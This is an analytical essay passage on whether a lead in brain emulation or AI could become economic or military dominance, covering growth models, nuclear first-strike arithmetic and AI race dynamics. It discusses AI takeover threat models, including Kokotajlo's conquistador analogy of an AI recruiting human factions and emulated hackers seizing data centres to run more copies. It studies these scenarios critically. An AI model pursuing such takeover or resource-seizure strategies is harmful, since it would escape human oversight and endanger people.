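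Hanson is right that obedient workers don't amount to world domination, and the unexplained model is weak evidence. But Hanson's precautions would work best for the kind of project Shulman had in mind, which would own all the machines, make all the copies and employ nobody who could escape to a competitor. Whoever could choose the template and start or stop the copies would control such a project. That could be a handful of people, and the government paying for the project might not share that control.

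## Could a head start become economic dominance?

A modern economy can build machines quickly, but it takes about twenty years to raise and train another worker. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, argued that the resulting shortage of workers holds growth back, because a worker with 1,000 machines produces little more than a worker with 500. If factories could make substitutes for workers, output could grow as fast as the factories could build the hardware. Hanson thought the economy might then double every month or even every week, compared with about every 15 years now.

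Suppose the hardware for one copy costs $200,000 and the copy earns $400,000 a year after running costs. It can pay for a second copy in six months, and those two can pay for two more in the next six. But this doubling can't start while an emulation costs more to run than it earns. On 2026 hardware, nearly every extra copy would lose money, so growth of this kind would require the hardware of a later decade or much more efficient software.

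### How fast could the economy double?

Hanson based his best-known growth estimate on history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that the number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years and the number of farmers about every 900 years, while industrial output doubles about every 15 years. Each era grew 60 to 250 times as fast as the one before. He concluded that another such jump would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, though dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Both ranges are extrapolated from only two past transitions, which is very little evidence.

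His formal model gives slower growth. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, added machine workers to a standard model of the economy. Once machines can do every job, steady growth follows this equation:

growth rate = (g + m · c) / (1 − k − m)

Hanson set g, the yearly improvement in technology generally, at 1%. He let computer prices halve every two years, which makes c, the rate at which computers get cheaper, about 35%. He set m, the share of output that goes to computers and machine workers, at 0.27, and k, the share that goes to other capital, at 0.5. Output then grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. Without machine workers, output in the same model doubles every 16 years. Raising both shares by a fifth cuts the 18-month doubling time to less than six months, while keeping a few jobs that only humans can do lengthens it to 27 months.

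Nearly all the acceleration comes from cheaper computers. If chips improved by 30% a year, their historical rate, the doubling time would be about two years. If they stopped getting cheaper, growth would fall back to about 4% a year, roughly what the model gives without machine workers. Hanson also assumed that new capital is available instantly and never wears out, which overstates growth. But he held the pace of technological progress fixed, and when he let technology improve with production experience instead, growth could accelerate without limit.

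### Chip factories, power and materials

For *The Age of Em*, Hanson chose a doubling time of one month. Part of his case, which Caplan quotes on Econlib, was that some 3D printers can print about half their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in five weeks. But these printers can't make their own motors or chips, which need far more elaborate factories.

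Caplan replied that hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning rules, natural resources and location, would slow growth. He said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. He and Hanson may disagree less about theory than this suggests. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that Caplan seemed to accept that standard models can predict far faster growth once factories make substitutes for workers.

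Better evidence comes from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, uses American tables in a model to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow with today's production methods. In the model, the economy could double in about a year if it concentrated on the industries it needs to reproduce itself, even allowing for construction delays and resource depletion. With moderate saving rates, doubling would take about two years.

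An industry's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything used to make it. The industry with the longest payback time limits how fast the whole economy can keep growing. According to a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, that industry is currently energy.

Energy would be an even greater problem for emulations on 2026 hardware. At 17 megawatts each, a million copies would use about five times the electricity the world generates. Chips would have to become far more efficient before emulations could make up much of the workforce. The world's stock of AI computing power has recently been doubling in under nine months, but this shows only that a small industry can grow quickly by drawing on a large economy. Once chips and power stations made up most of the economy, most of the resources for further growth would have to come from those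 industries themselves.

*The Industrial Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three stages through which growth might eventually become faster. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally nanotechnology builds things on a very small scale. The paper estimates that directing human workers would raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that robot factories could reproduce themselves about once a year with current technology. Doubling in days or weeks would require nanotechnology. Emulated engineers might develop it, but no existing factory shows that it would work.

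Economists disagree about whether even the slower kind of explosion is likely. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed growth models and concluded that fully automating production would change growth dramatically, because machines could then reproduce themselves. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, describes the opposing view of Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who argue that "weak links", the tasks that remain hard to automate, hold back everything that depends on them. They estimate that AI will raise output by only about 4% by 2040. Emulations would remove the weak links in desk work but would still need robots for physical work, so growth would probably speed up less than Hanson's model implies until good robots were plentiful.

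### How much is a year's lead worth?

Suppose two economies grow equally fast once they have emulations, but one gets them later and hardly grows in the meantime. If the head start is L and the doubling time is D, the leader's output relative to its rival's is multiplied by:

2^(L/D)

The last column of the table applies this to a country that starts with a quarter of world output and gets emulations a year before everyone else.

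| Doubling time | Multiplier from a 3-month lead | Multiplier from a 1-year lead | Share of world output after a 1-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.01 | 1.05 | 26% |
| 18 months | 1.1 | 1.6 | 35% |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 2 | 40% |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 4 | 57% |
| 1 month | 8 | 4,096 | 99.9% |

A one-year lead therefore produces dominance only if growth is very fast. To reach 90% of world output, this country would have to double its production about every two and a half months. If its production doubled every year, as current production methods might allow, it would become much richer than any rival but would still produce less than the others combined.

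Growth would also take time to reach its highest speed. In a later statement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expected a transition of roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. A one-year lead would give little economic advantage early in that decade but a large one at the end, when the economy would double many more times in a year. To gain that larger advantage, the leader would have to stay about a year ahead for several years, even though the rival would have its own emulations for most of that time.

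### Renting out the copies or keeping them

A leader that rents out emulated workers earns money immediately, but it also helps its customers grow. Hanson thought the leader would probably find the revenue irresistible. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, he compared emulation to other technologies that displace competitors by lowering costs, and expected firms and nations to adopt it because it was profitable.

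Shulman expected the leader to protect its monopoly instead. He added that a chief executive might see little point in profits if releasing emulations would soon upset the economic system in which they could be spent. This reasoning applies mainly to executives who expect very rapid change. One who expected the economy to double every two years would have much more use for the money.

The number of sellers affects who gains from renting emulated workers. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $50 an hour to run and does work worth $200 an hour to a customer. A monopolist could charge $190 and keep $140 of the $150 gain. If several firms offered equally good engineers, competition would push the price towards $50, and customers would keep nearly all of the gain. Even the monopolist's customer gets more than the remaining $10, though. If the engineer improves the customer's chip factory, the customer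 can later use that factory to catch up.

The leader could also keep the software on its own computers and sell only remote services, such as phone conversations with an emulation or the anonymous books and games in Shulman's scenario. Yudkowsky pointed out that many information companies already keep their source code private and sell services or products instead. Shulman also imagined a secret project asking a few dozen billionaires and company heads for server time. To prove it had an emulation, the project would run it at a thousand times real time and produce complex original text on a requested subject immediately. At five times real time, the demonstration would be much less convincing, because a hidden team of human writers might do as well.

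The leader could fund much of its expansion by selling services, without giving away the technology. Selling only entertainment would also give rivals little help with their factories. But the leader would still have to buy any chips, minerals and power equipment it couldn't produce itself.

Being first might remain profitable even after rivals had emulations. In his Extropy essay, Hanson argued that the first people emulated could have a strong advantage if scanning a new person cost far more than copying an existing emulation. These early emulations would also have more experience and a proven record, and billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill almost all the jobs. Whoever owned the originals could keep much of the market, at least until someone offered better workers. This large commercial lead would depend on rivals continuing to buy.

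### What would everyone else gain?

Hanson expected wages to fall and total wealth to rise, so people who owned shares, land or other property could become richer without working. He said in his talk that if the economy doubled every week, so would an investment portfolio. A country without emulations could benefit too if its citizens owned part of the leader's economy. It could also sell the leader metals, energy or the use of its factories.

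The leader in brain emulation could harm countries it never trades with by competing with them for resources and customers. It could buy most of the world's copper and fuel, making both more expensive, and undercut those countries' exports elsewhere. A commenter on Econlib overlooked this competition in concluding that nobody need lose. The commenter reasoned that if the owners of emulations refuse to trade, everyone else is as well off as before, and if they do trade, it is because both sides gain.

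Trade can also make a country richer while it falls far behind the leader. If its output triples while the leader's grows a thousandfold, its citizens may live very well but will have little bargaining power. Any income from shares in the leader's firms would depend on the leader's courts continuing to respect foreign ownership.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether the country leading in designed AI could reach this position without attacking anyone. Davidson assumes that growth keeps accelerating. At today's 3% growth, a country whose output is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead. By the time output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, so the leader produces 128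 times as much as its rival.

Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade with one another grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to succeed alone. He thinks the United States might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise relative to other countries would give the United States about 70%. The comparison is weak because Britain started from only 1% and took four centuries. An alliance looks more realistic, because by Davidson's figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce just over half.

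Davidson thinks a more serious objection is that laggards can copy technology that leaders had to invent, by buying the product and taking it apart. American AI companies would also want to sell to foreign manufacturers, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. In his example, German workers follow instructions from American AI to build better robots in existing German factories. The German government can tax those robots, which then build the next generation in Germany too.

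To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that would make its own country richer. Davidson thinks the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort of this kind. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) sets out the aim of keeping the United States in the lead in AI, which is a much weaker aim than stopping everyone else from catching up. American exporters would have good reason to resist the stronger aim. A small group that had seized power might be more willing to give up the income from those sales.

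Even a successful leader might not stay ahead for good, because its growth would slow as its technology approached physical limits, and others could then catch up. Davidson suggests that a leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space first, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But a country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of those resources.

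He considers it unlikely, though plausible, that a single company could outgrow the world. In his example, a company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals match its AI. It would have to double its capital every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, he later suggested that a six-month lead and $250 billion might be more realistic. The company would then have to double its capital about every 17 days on average, and he still thought it unlikely to succeed.

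### Could suppliers and imitators keep up?

The sharpest disagreement in that discussion was about how quickly rivals could copy the leader's products. A commenter who had worked on the AI 2027 forecast argued that if the leader's economy was advancing a hundred times faster than normal, human engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to reverse-engineer a product, which would be obsolete by the time they had copied it. A six-month lead might then be enough even for China, or perhaps Israel, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson replied that the imitators would have AI too. The commenter answered that AI six months behind the leader's would be far too slow, and Davidson accepted that this could be true while AI software was improving very quickly.

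Brain emulation gives the leader less of this advantage. Emulated engineers running at five times real time would fall far short of a hundredfold speedup over human engineers, and rivals could probably use designed AI to study the leader's products.

The leader would depend on foreign suppliers too. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson argued that ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the laggard instead. The commenter thought a leader with superhuman AI could hack ASML, buy it, or pay its suppliers to help build a replacement. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because much of ASML's knowledge is in people's heads or on machines that aren't connected to the internet. He also expected that building a replacement would take many months, even with the suppliers' help.

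Dependence on chip suppliers would be especially serious for an emulation project, because the leader's workforce would stop growing if a supplier stopped deliveries. A leader with only a year's head start might spend most of that year replacing the supplier. Davidson conceded that ASML's position would be much weaker if the leader could keep everyone else from catching up for years, since ASML would have no other customer to wait for.

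Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, questioned whether outgrowing the rest of the world would amount to a decisive strategic advantage. He wrote to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either country, largely because both have nuclear weapons.

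## Could a head start become military dominance?

The first holder of brain emulation could become dangerous before it outgrew the world economy. It could assign its copies to military work from the first day, and a small economy with much better weapons can defeat a larger one. But Winter-Levy's objection would still apply, because a rival with nuclear weapons can destroy the leader's cities even after losing every battle. The leader would have to either disarm that rival or be willing to suffer retaliation.

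### What copied experts could add to an army

Emulated engineers running at five times real time could do five subjective years of weapons design in a one-year head start, but the weapons would still have to be built. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that a brilliant idea for a drone swarm needs factories and many small production decisions, and that an army must then reorganise to use the swarm. Large weapons take longest. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Even if emulated engineers halved that time, the submarine would arrive years after the head start ended. They could do more for weapons that already exist in large numbers and depend on software,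 such as drones, because a better guidance program needs testing but no new factory.

Intelligence work depends less on factories. In an interview about AI and nuclear deterrence, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours in March 2026, Winter-Levy said that American satellites and intercepts already collect more than human analysts can digest. Copies of one excellent analyst could work through the backlog, and rivals might not notice, because the leader wouldn't be building new satellites or bases. But the copies couldn't find anything the sensors had missed. Intelligence analysis is probably the fastest way to turn copied people into military power, though rivals with designed AI could do much of the same work.

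Copying would also help with cyber operations, since one hacker who had spent months learning a rival's network could become hundreds who knew it equally well. But they couldn't rehearse an attack on a real nuclear command network, because the intrusion might look like the start of a war, and a mock-up would only be as accurate as their knowledge of a very secret system. Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation would be more likely to destabilise geopolitics if computing time turned out to be easy to steal. Emulated hackers could then take over machines and use them to run more copies. On 2026 hardware, they would have to capture most of a large data centre to run one more copy, because each one needs about 20,000 chips close together.

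An air force could save the state of one emulated pilot after years of flying and start a copy for every aircraft it owned. Shulman imagined staffing whole armies this way and replacing each copy before its loyalties could drift. The supply of aircraft, or of robots for infantry, would then be the limit. On 2026 hardware, the computer running the pilot draws 17 megawatts, too much for it to go in the plane, so the pilot would have to fly by a radio link that the enemy could jam. A signal relayed through a geostationary satellite takes about a quarter of a second each way. A pilot running at five times real time would experience that as more than a second, so its speed would help little in air combat. Speed would be more useful to a copied general, since planning a campaign takes weeks. But an enemy who learned the habits of one copy would know how the others thought.

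Against a country without nuclear weapons, these advantages might be enough. Fearon gives the example of Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But he guesses that better surveillance and targeting will generally favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use the term "subnuclear dominance" for the ability to subdue others without disturbing nuclear deterrence. They contrast it with a "strategic monopoly", which would also overturn the nuclear balance. Only a strategic monopoly would meet Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

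### What it would take to disarm a nuclear rival

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Lalwani described three ways to remove that ability. An attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build defences that stop whatever the rival manages to fire.

Destroying all the weapons requires near perfection. If a rival hides 100 launchers at sea and on its roads, and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9% per launcher, it has about a one-in-ten chance of missing at least one. The attacker also couldn't be confident in these percentages, because nobody can test such an attack in advance. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds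 of an operation with thousands of uncertain steps.

Submarines are the hardest targets. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the ocean distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Better analysis might find them by combining sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of their faint wakes. Defenders could respond by jamming the sensors or playing submarine recordings underwater. Fearon relays a suggestion that they could even move the submarines to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. According to Winter-Levy, Tom Stefanick, who has studied these countermeasures, thinks missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. The earliest estimated dates for human brain emulation fall near the end of those 20 years.

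Mobile launchers, the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, look more vulnerable. Analysts have plenty of pictures of them to help narrow the search, and many copies of an emulation could share that work. But crews can hide the launchers at little expense by covering roads with netting, building decoys, and moving at night or under cloud.

Disabling the command network might not prevent retaliation either. The American network has more than 150 systems, and some states have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions in case Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch its missiles automatically if its leadership was gone. Winter-Levy thought cyber attacks were the most plausible way for AI to help an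 attacker disable the command network, mainly by giving the attacker more time for other attacks.

Missile defence is harder still. Winter-Levy said the United States was considering spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect shield wouldn't stop a bomb that arrived by ship or truck. Ukraine recently smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

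*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the high cost of countering nuclear weapons has protected deterrence more than physical limits have. A defender who needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile spends more than the attacker, but would spend less if the interceptor cost $100,000. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The leader in AI could then afford radar satellites watching every ocean, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate, low-yield warheads might also cut deaths in a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the taboo against it.

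Emulated engineers could supply the same cheap intellectual labour once the hardware to run them was cheap enough. But Pimpale's figures don't quite support a tenfold saving. At the two launch companies he examines, research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. If all that work became free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and parts, where some of the cost is also engineering but some is metal, welding and launch operations.

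Rivals would also see the satellites and interceptors going up and have time to respond. The leader would have to build faster than they could adapt, and the Cold War shows that one side can stay ahead in this way for a while. At times between the 1960s and 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. Even then, according to Winter-Levy, the United States could never have destroyed all the Soviet weapons at once.

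Analysts still disagree about more advanced technology. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects that even a disarming strike aided by an early superintelligence might leave dozens of warheads usable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) survey the debate in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and warn that even a groundless fear of such a strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. An emulation project with a one-year lead and researchers running at five times real time seems unlikely to be able to disarm Russia or China, but that judgment would not carry over to a project with a ten-year lead and much cheaper hardware.

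Strategists also disagree about the value of destroying only part of a rival's arsenal. Most academics think that destroying 90% of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long put more weight on limiting the damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader that cared little about its losses might not need to disarm its rival completely.

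### Would a superorganism accept retaliation?

Shulman described two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will completely destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. If those inhabitants are emulations who care about their own survival, each faces a 90% chance of death, and the attack would be a disaster. The members of a superorganism see those deaths as no worse than the deletions they accept every day, and the survivors can make new copies as soon as they have built new hardware.

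A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show what this changes:

V* = (I + (1 − π) · D) / π

V* is the smallest prize that would justify a first strike, π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the loss incurred just by making the attempt. If I is negligible, the prize has to be worth as much as the damage when π is 50%, but only a ninth as much when π is 90%. Without making the strike more likely to succeed, devotion to the group makes D much smaller, so a superorganism might attack at odds that would deter anyone else.

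However, bombing differs from ordinary deletion because it destroys the chips a copy runs on, whereas deletion frees them for another copy. A population that has lost 90% of its hardware needs about 3.3 doublings to recover. That would take more than three years if production doubled every year, and longer if the bombs had also hit chip factories and power stations. Shulman expected the spoils of war to help pay for the new hardware, but in his example the first strike completely destroys the other power, so there might be little left to capture. Meanwhile, any third country that had stayed out of the war would be far ahead.

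The members themselves could survive as files. A saved brain of 3.5 petabytes would fit on about 120 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, and the leader could bury several sets. But they could do nothing until somebody rebuilt the computers. Unless robots could already run the mines, factories and power grid, rebuilding would require living people, and the retaliation would have killed most of them.

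The people deciding whether to attack may not share the copies' values either. Shulman was describing a society of superorganisms. During a head start on 2026 hardware, the leader would more likely be a state with at most a few thousand copies and many millions of citizens. Its president would probably have family in one of the target cities, so the prospect of losing 90% of the population would deter an attack about as strongly as it does now. Shulman's example becomes realistic if the copies control the weapons themselves, or if a ruler with a loyal emulated workforce no longer needs the population. The ruler is the greater worry in the early years, because a dictator can be indifferent to casualties without having millions of copies.

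Shulman's argument may apply better to threats than to war. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk and the weaker side can win if it cares more. A superorganism could accept great risk, and if its rivals believed that it didn't mind the losses, it might win disputes over distant territory without fighting. It would have much more trouble forcing a nuclear power to surrender, because a government fighting for its survival would also accept great risk.

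### Data centres as targets

Emulations would also be unusually easy to kill in large numbers. *The Age of Em* proposes that they might all live in a few giant cities, and Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a few big bombs could then destroy the entire population. On 2026 hardware they would be at least as concentrated, and an attack that disabled one site the size of Colossus 2 could stop 74 of them.

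The attacker might not need nuclear weapons. Delaney, writing about designed AI, notes that computing is very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage, for example by cutting fibre-optic cables or damaging a data centre's connection to the grid. A few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could wreck power grids and electronics across a whole country, which Delaney thinks might set AI development back by years. So a rival with only a handful of surviving missiles could threaten the workforce that gave the leader its advantage. Rivals might not attack before the leader was ready, but the leader would have to plan for the possibility.

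Hardened underground sites would help, though building them would use up part of the head start. Emulations that needed less hardware would help more. If a copy needed only 15 chips, the leader could hide thousands of copies in ordinary buildings.

### Why the United States didn't use its monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, so it faced no risk of nuclear retaliation, but it didn't try to disarm the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to ethics and politics. American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they didn't want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor.

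The United States also had less power than the word "monopoly" suggests. Its stockpile was nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, and reached about 170 only in 1949. In Katja Grace's discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant thought that bombing Soviet cities would have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. Another thought that a government would probably be too risk-averse to accept even odds of world domination or destruction. The United States instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all nuclear technology under an international body. The Soviet Union refused because the communist countries could be outvoted at the United Nations.

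This is a single case, involving a democracy that had just finished a world war. It does show that the first holder of a powerful weapon may choose not to use it, even against a rival it fears. But Groves had expected the monopoly to last far longer than it did, so there seemed little need to hurry. An emulation leader that knew it was only a year ahead would face much more pressure to act, and a small group controlling a project might not have to worry about public opinion.

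Winter-Levy adds that technological superiority doesn't guarantee political control, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Copied officials might make an occupation easier to staff, but they would still need soldiers or robots on the ground.

### What small forces have conquered

The usual counterexample is the Spanish conquest of the Americas. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, uses these cases to argue against what he calls a simplistic model of military takeover, in which a conqueror must be stronger than everyone else combined. In his view, the Spaniards won because they had somewhat better technology and much more experience of conquest and diplomacy. He recapped the argument in a talk, *Lessons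 on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*.

Critics replied that smallpox and other diseases were mainly responsible for the Spanish conquests. The disagreement is partly about how much an epidemic weakens a state. If an empire that loses 90% of its people becomes only about 90% weaker, the Spaniards still beat enormous odds. But if such a loss also destroys the chain of command, they were fighting the remains of an empire. Kokotajlo's best counterexample is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early 1500s without such help from disease. His enemies had fairly similar technology, although Portuguese ships were probably better.

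A participant in Grace's discussion objected that the Spanish forces numbered far more than a few hundred, because many local rebels joined them. By one estimate, 98% of Cortés's army was native. Kokotajlo replied that an AI trying to take over could recruit human factions in the same way. An emulation leader could too, perhaps by assigning a copy of its best negotiator to every capital and giving each copy several subjective years to study the country. After reading several histories of the conquests, Kokotajlo said his overall opinion hadn't changed.

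Modern governments would be harder to fool, since they know how these conquests happened. Japan faced much better-armed foreigners in the 1850s and modernised in time to stay independent. The Aztecs and Incas also had no way to strike back at Spain, so their defeat is weak evidence about an open attack on a nuclear power, though it may be better evidence about intrigue. In 1757 Robert Clive won Bengal for the East India Company largely by persuading the commander of the opposing army to change sides. A leader that gained control of a nuclear rival's government in this way wouldn't have to find its submarines to prevent retaliation.

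## Would states race for emulation, and could they do it in secret?

A government that feared losing its independence to a rival's emulations would have reason to develop emulation first, hide its progress, or attack before the rival finished. Shulman and Hanson debated whether this fear would be justified in a November 2008 exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky later reprinted.

### Shulman and Hanson on war

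Shulman expected that a state able to safely disarm all the others would do so. He also thought cheap emulations would remove the main selfish reason for treating a conquered population well. A conqueror can usually gain by taxing people or trading with them, but gains little once emulations make a person's work worth less than the cost of feeding them. Still, he expected most such states to kill only to stop others from getting the same technology, rather than plan a massacre.

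In his view, a technology that lets the first owner take everything produces an unstable arms race. Other states must then either agree on treaties backed by inspection or trust the leader's motives, and he preferred treaties.

Shulman very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood emulation would leave it to a private firm. He thought governments would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles, because emulations would make it impossible for most people to earn a living, reduce biological humans to a small minority and upset the military balance.

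Hanson replied that nuclear weapons are good only for war, whereas emulation is mainly a way to make labour cheaper. A week later, in a post called "Total Tech Wars", he argued that every new technology creates winners and losers, so anyone can describe it as a war, and that description can be self-fulfilling. If one powerful group believes it is in a fight to the finish, it stops sharing and puts everything into winning, and the others may have to do the same. He asked why emulation should be more warlike than other big technologies. He added that governments have wasted a lot on technology races because they choose races badly and overestimate the benefits of being first.

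James Miller thought Hanson was relying too much on the recent decline of war. He argued that war is rare now because countries seldom gain from it, and he cited the Yanomamö of the Amazon, among whom more than a third of men die in warfare. Hanson agreed that war can benefit those who wage it but saw no particular reason to think it would in the case of emulation.

Hanson and Shulman disagreed less than they seemed to. Hanson accepted that a group that made the last modelling breakthrough when computers were already cheap could become enormously rich, and might turn its wealth into an overwhelming military advantage if it thought it was at war. Shulman knew that expecting an arms race can help to cause one. They differed on how much power a lead would give. Shulman's argument requires that the leader could disarm everyone else without suffering unacceptable losses, while Hanson's requires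 that it couldn't, or at least that it would gain more from trade.

Yudkowsky described three possibilities:

- Progress is gradual enough that nobody can dominate, even if every project keeps its work to itself.
- One project can pull ahead and dominate if the others keep secrets too, but not if they all share what they learn.
- One project gets the chance to take over even if everyone has shared everything up to that point.

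Hanson thought expectations could decide the outcome only if sharing would have prevented domination. That seems too narrow, because a frightened state can start a war over an advantage that doesn't exist. On 2026 hardware, a one-year lead in emulation probably wouldn't allow domination, since it would provide only a few hundred expensive copies. With the cheaper hardware of the 2040s or later, domination becomes more plausible, and Hanson's warning matters most then.

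But governments have to act before they know which description is right, and Shulman's prediction that they would race only requires them to be afraid. The United States began its atomic bomb programme largely because it feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, yet the programme continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on those grounds. Hanson could point out that the rival was barely competing, and Shulman could cite the programme as proof that governments race anyway.

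The record on nationalisation is mixed. In 1946, Congress gave the government a monopoly on nuclear materials, but only after two atomic bombs had been dropped on Japan. Governments have so far left the most capable designed AI in private hands, even though its makers predict that it, too, will cause mass unemployment and change the balance of power. A president might therefore wait for a convincing demonstration of emulation before nationalising the firm that developed it. The state could also get much of the benefit without a formal seizure by classifying the work, forbidding exports or becoming the firm's main customer.

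### When a race might start

Miller expected a race to begin years before emulations were useful. In "Billion Dollar Bots", his contribution to the 2008 debate, a group with $300 million rents about $3 billion worth of hardware for 1,000 off-peak hours. It runs one emulation at perhaps a tenth of human speed, mainly for the prestige. Because computing keeps getting cheaper, everyone can now see that useful emulations are coming, and governments spend trillions of dollars on their own projects.

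Miller compared the American and Chinese militaries to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer that everyone slowed down and took care, but each does better by taking risks, whatever the other does. He hoped the United States would be so far ahead that China wouldn't try, but he doubted it given China's growth.

His budget for the demonstration was generous. Once somebody had a scan and a working model, running 20,000 chips for 1,000 hours at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $40 million. The scan would cost much more, and the number of possible competitors depends heavily on which kind of microscope works. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts the cost of a human wiring map at $100 billion, which few states could pay. A rough estimate from 2026, based on a different kind of microscope, is closer to a few billion, which dozens of states and companies could afford.

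### Why competitors cut corners

The best-known model of such a race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They designed it for AI but thought it would fit any technology that gives a large advantage to whoever develops it first.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so a less capable team can beat a more capable one by taking fewer precautions. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

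A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s · e to it. But the team also takes an extra risk ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

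s · e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e · n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the team takes every precaution. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by taking risks. The safety level falls to one fifth, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

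The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Reducing enmity between teams or making skill more important either helps or does no harm. Adding teams usually makes things worse, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

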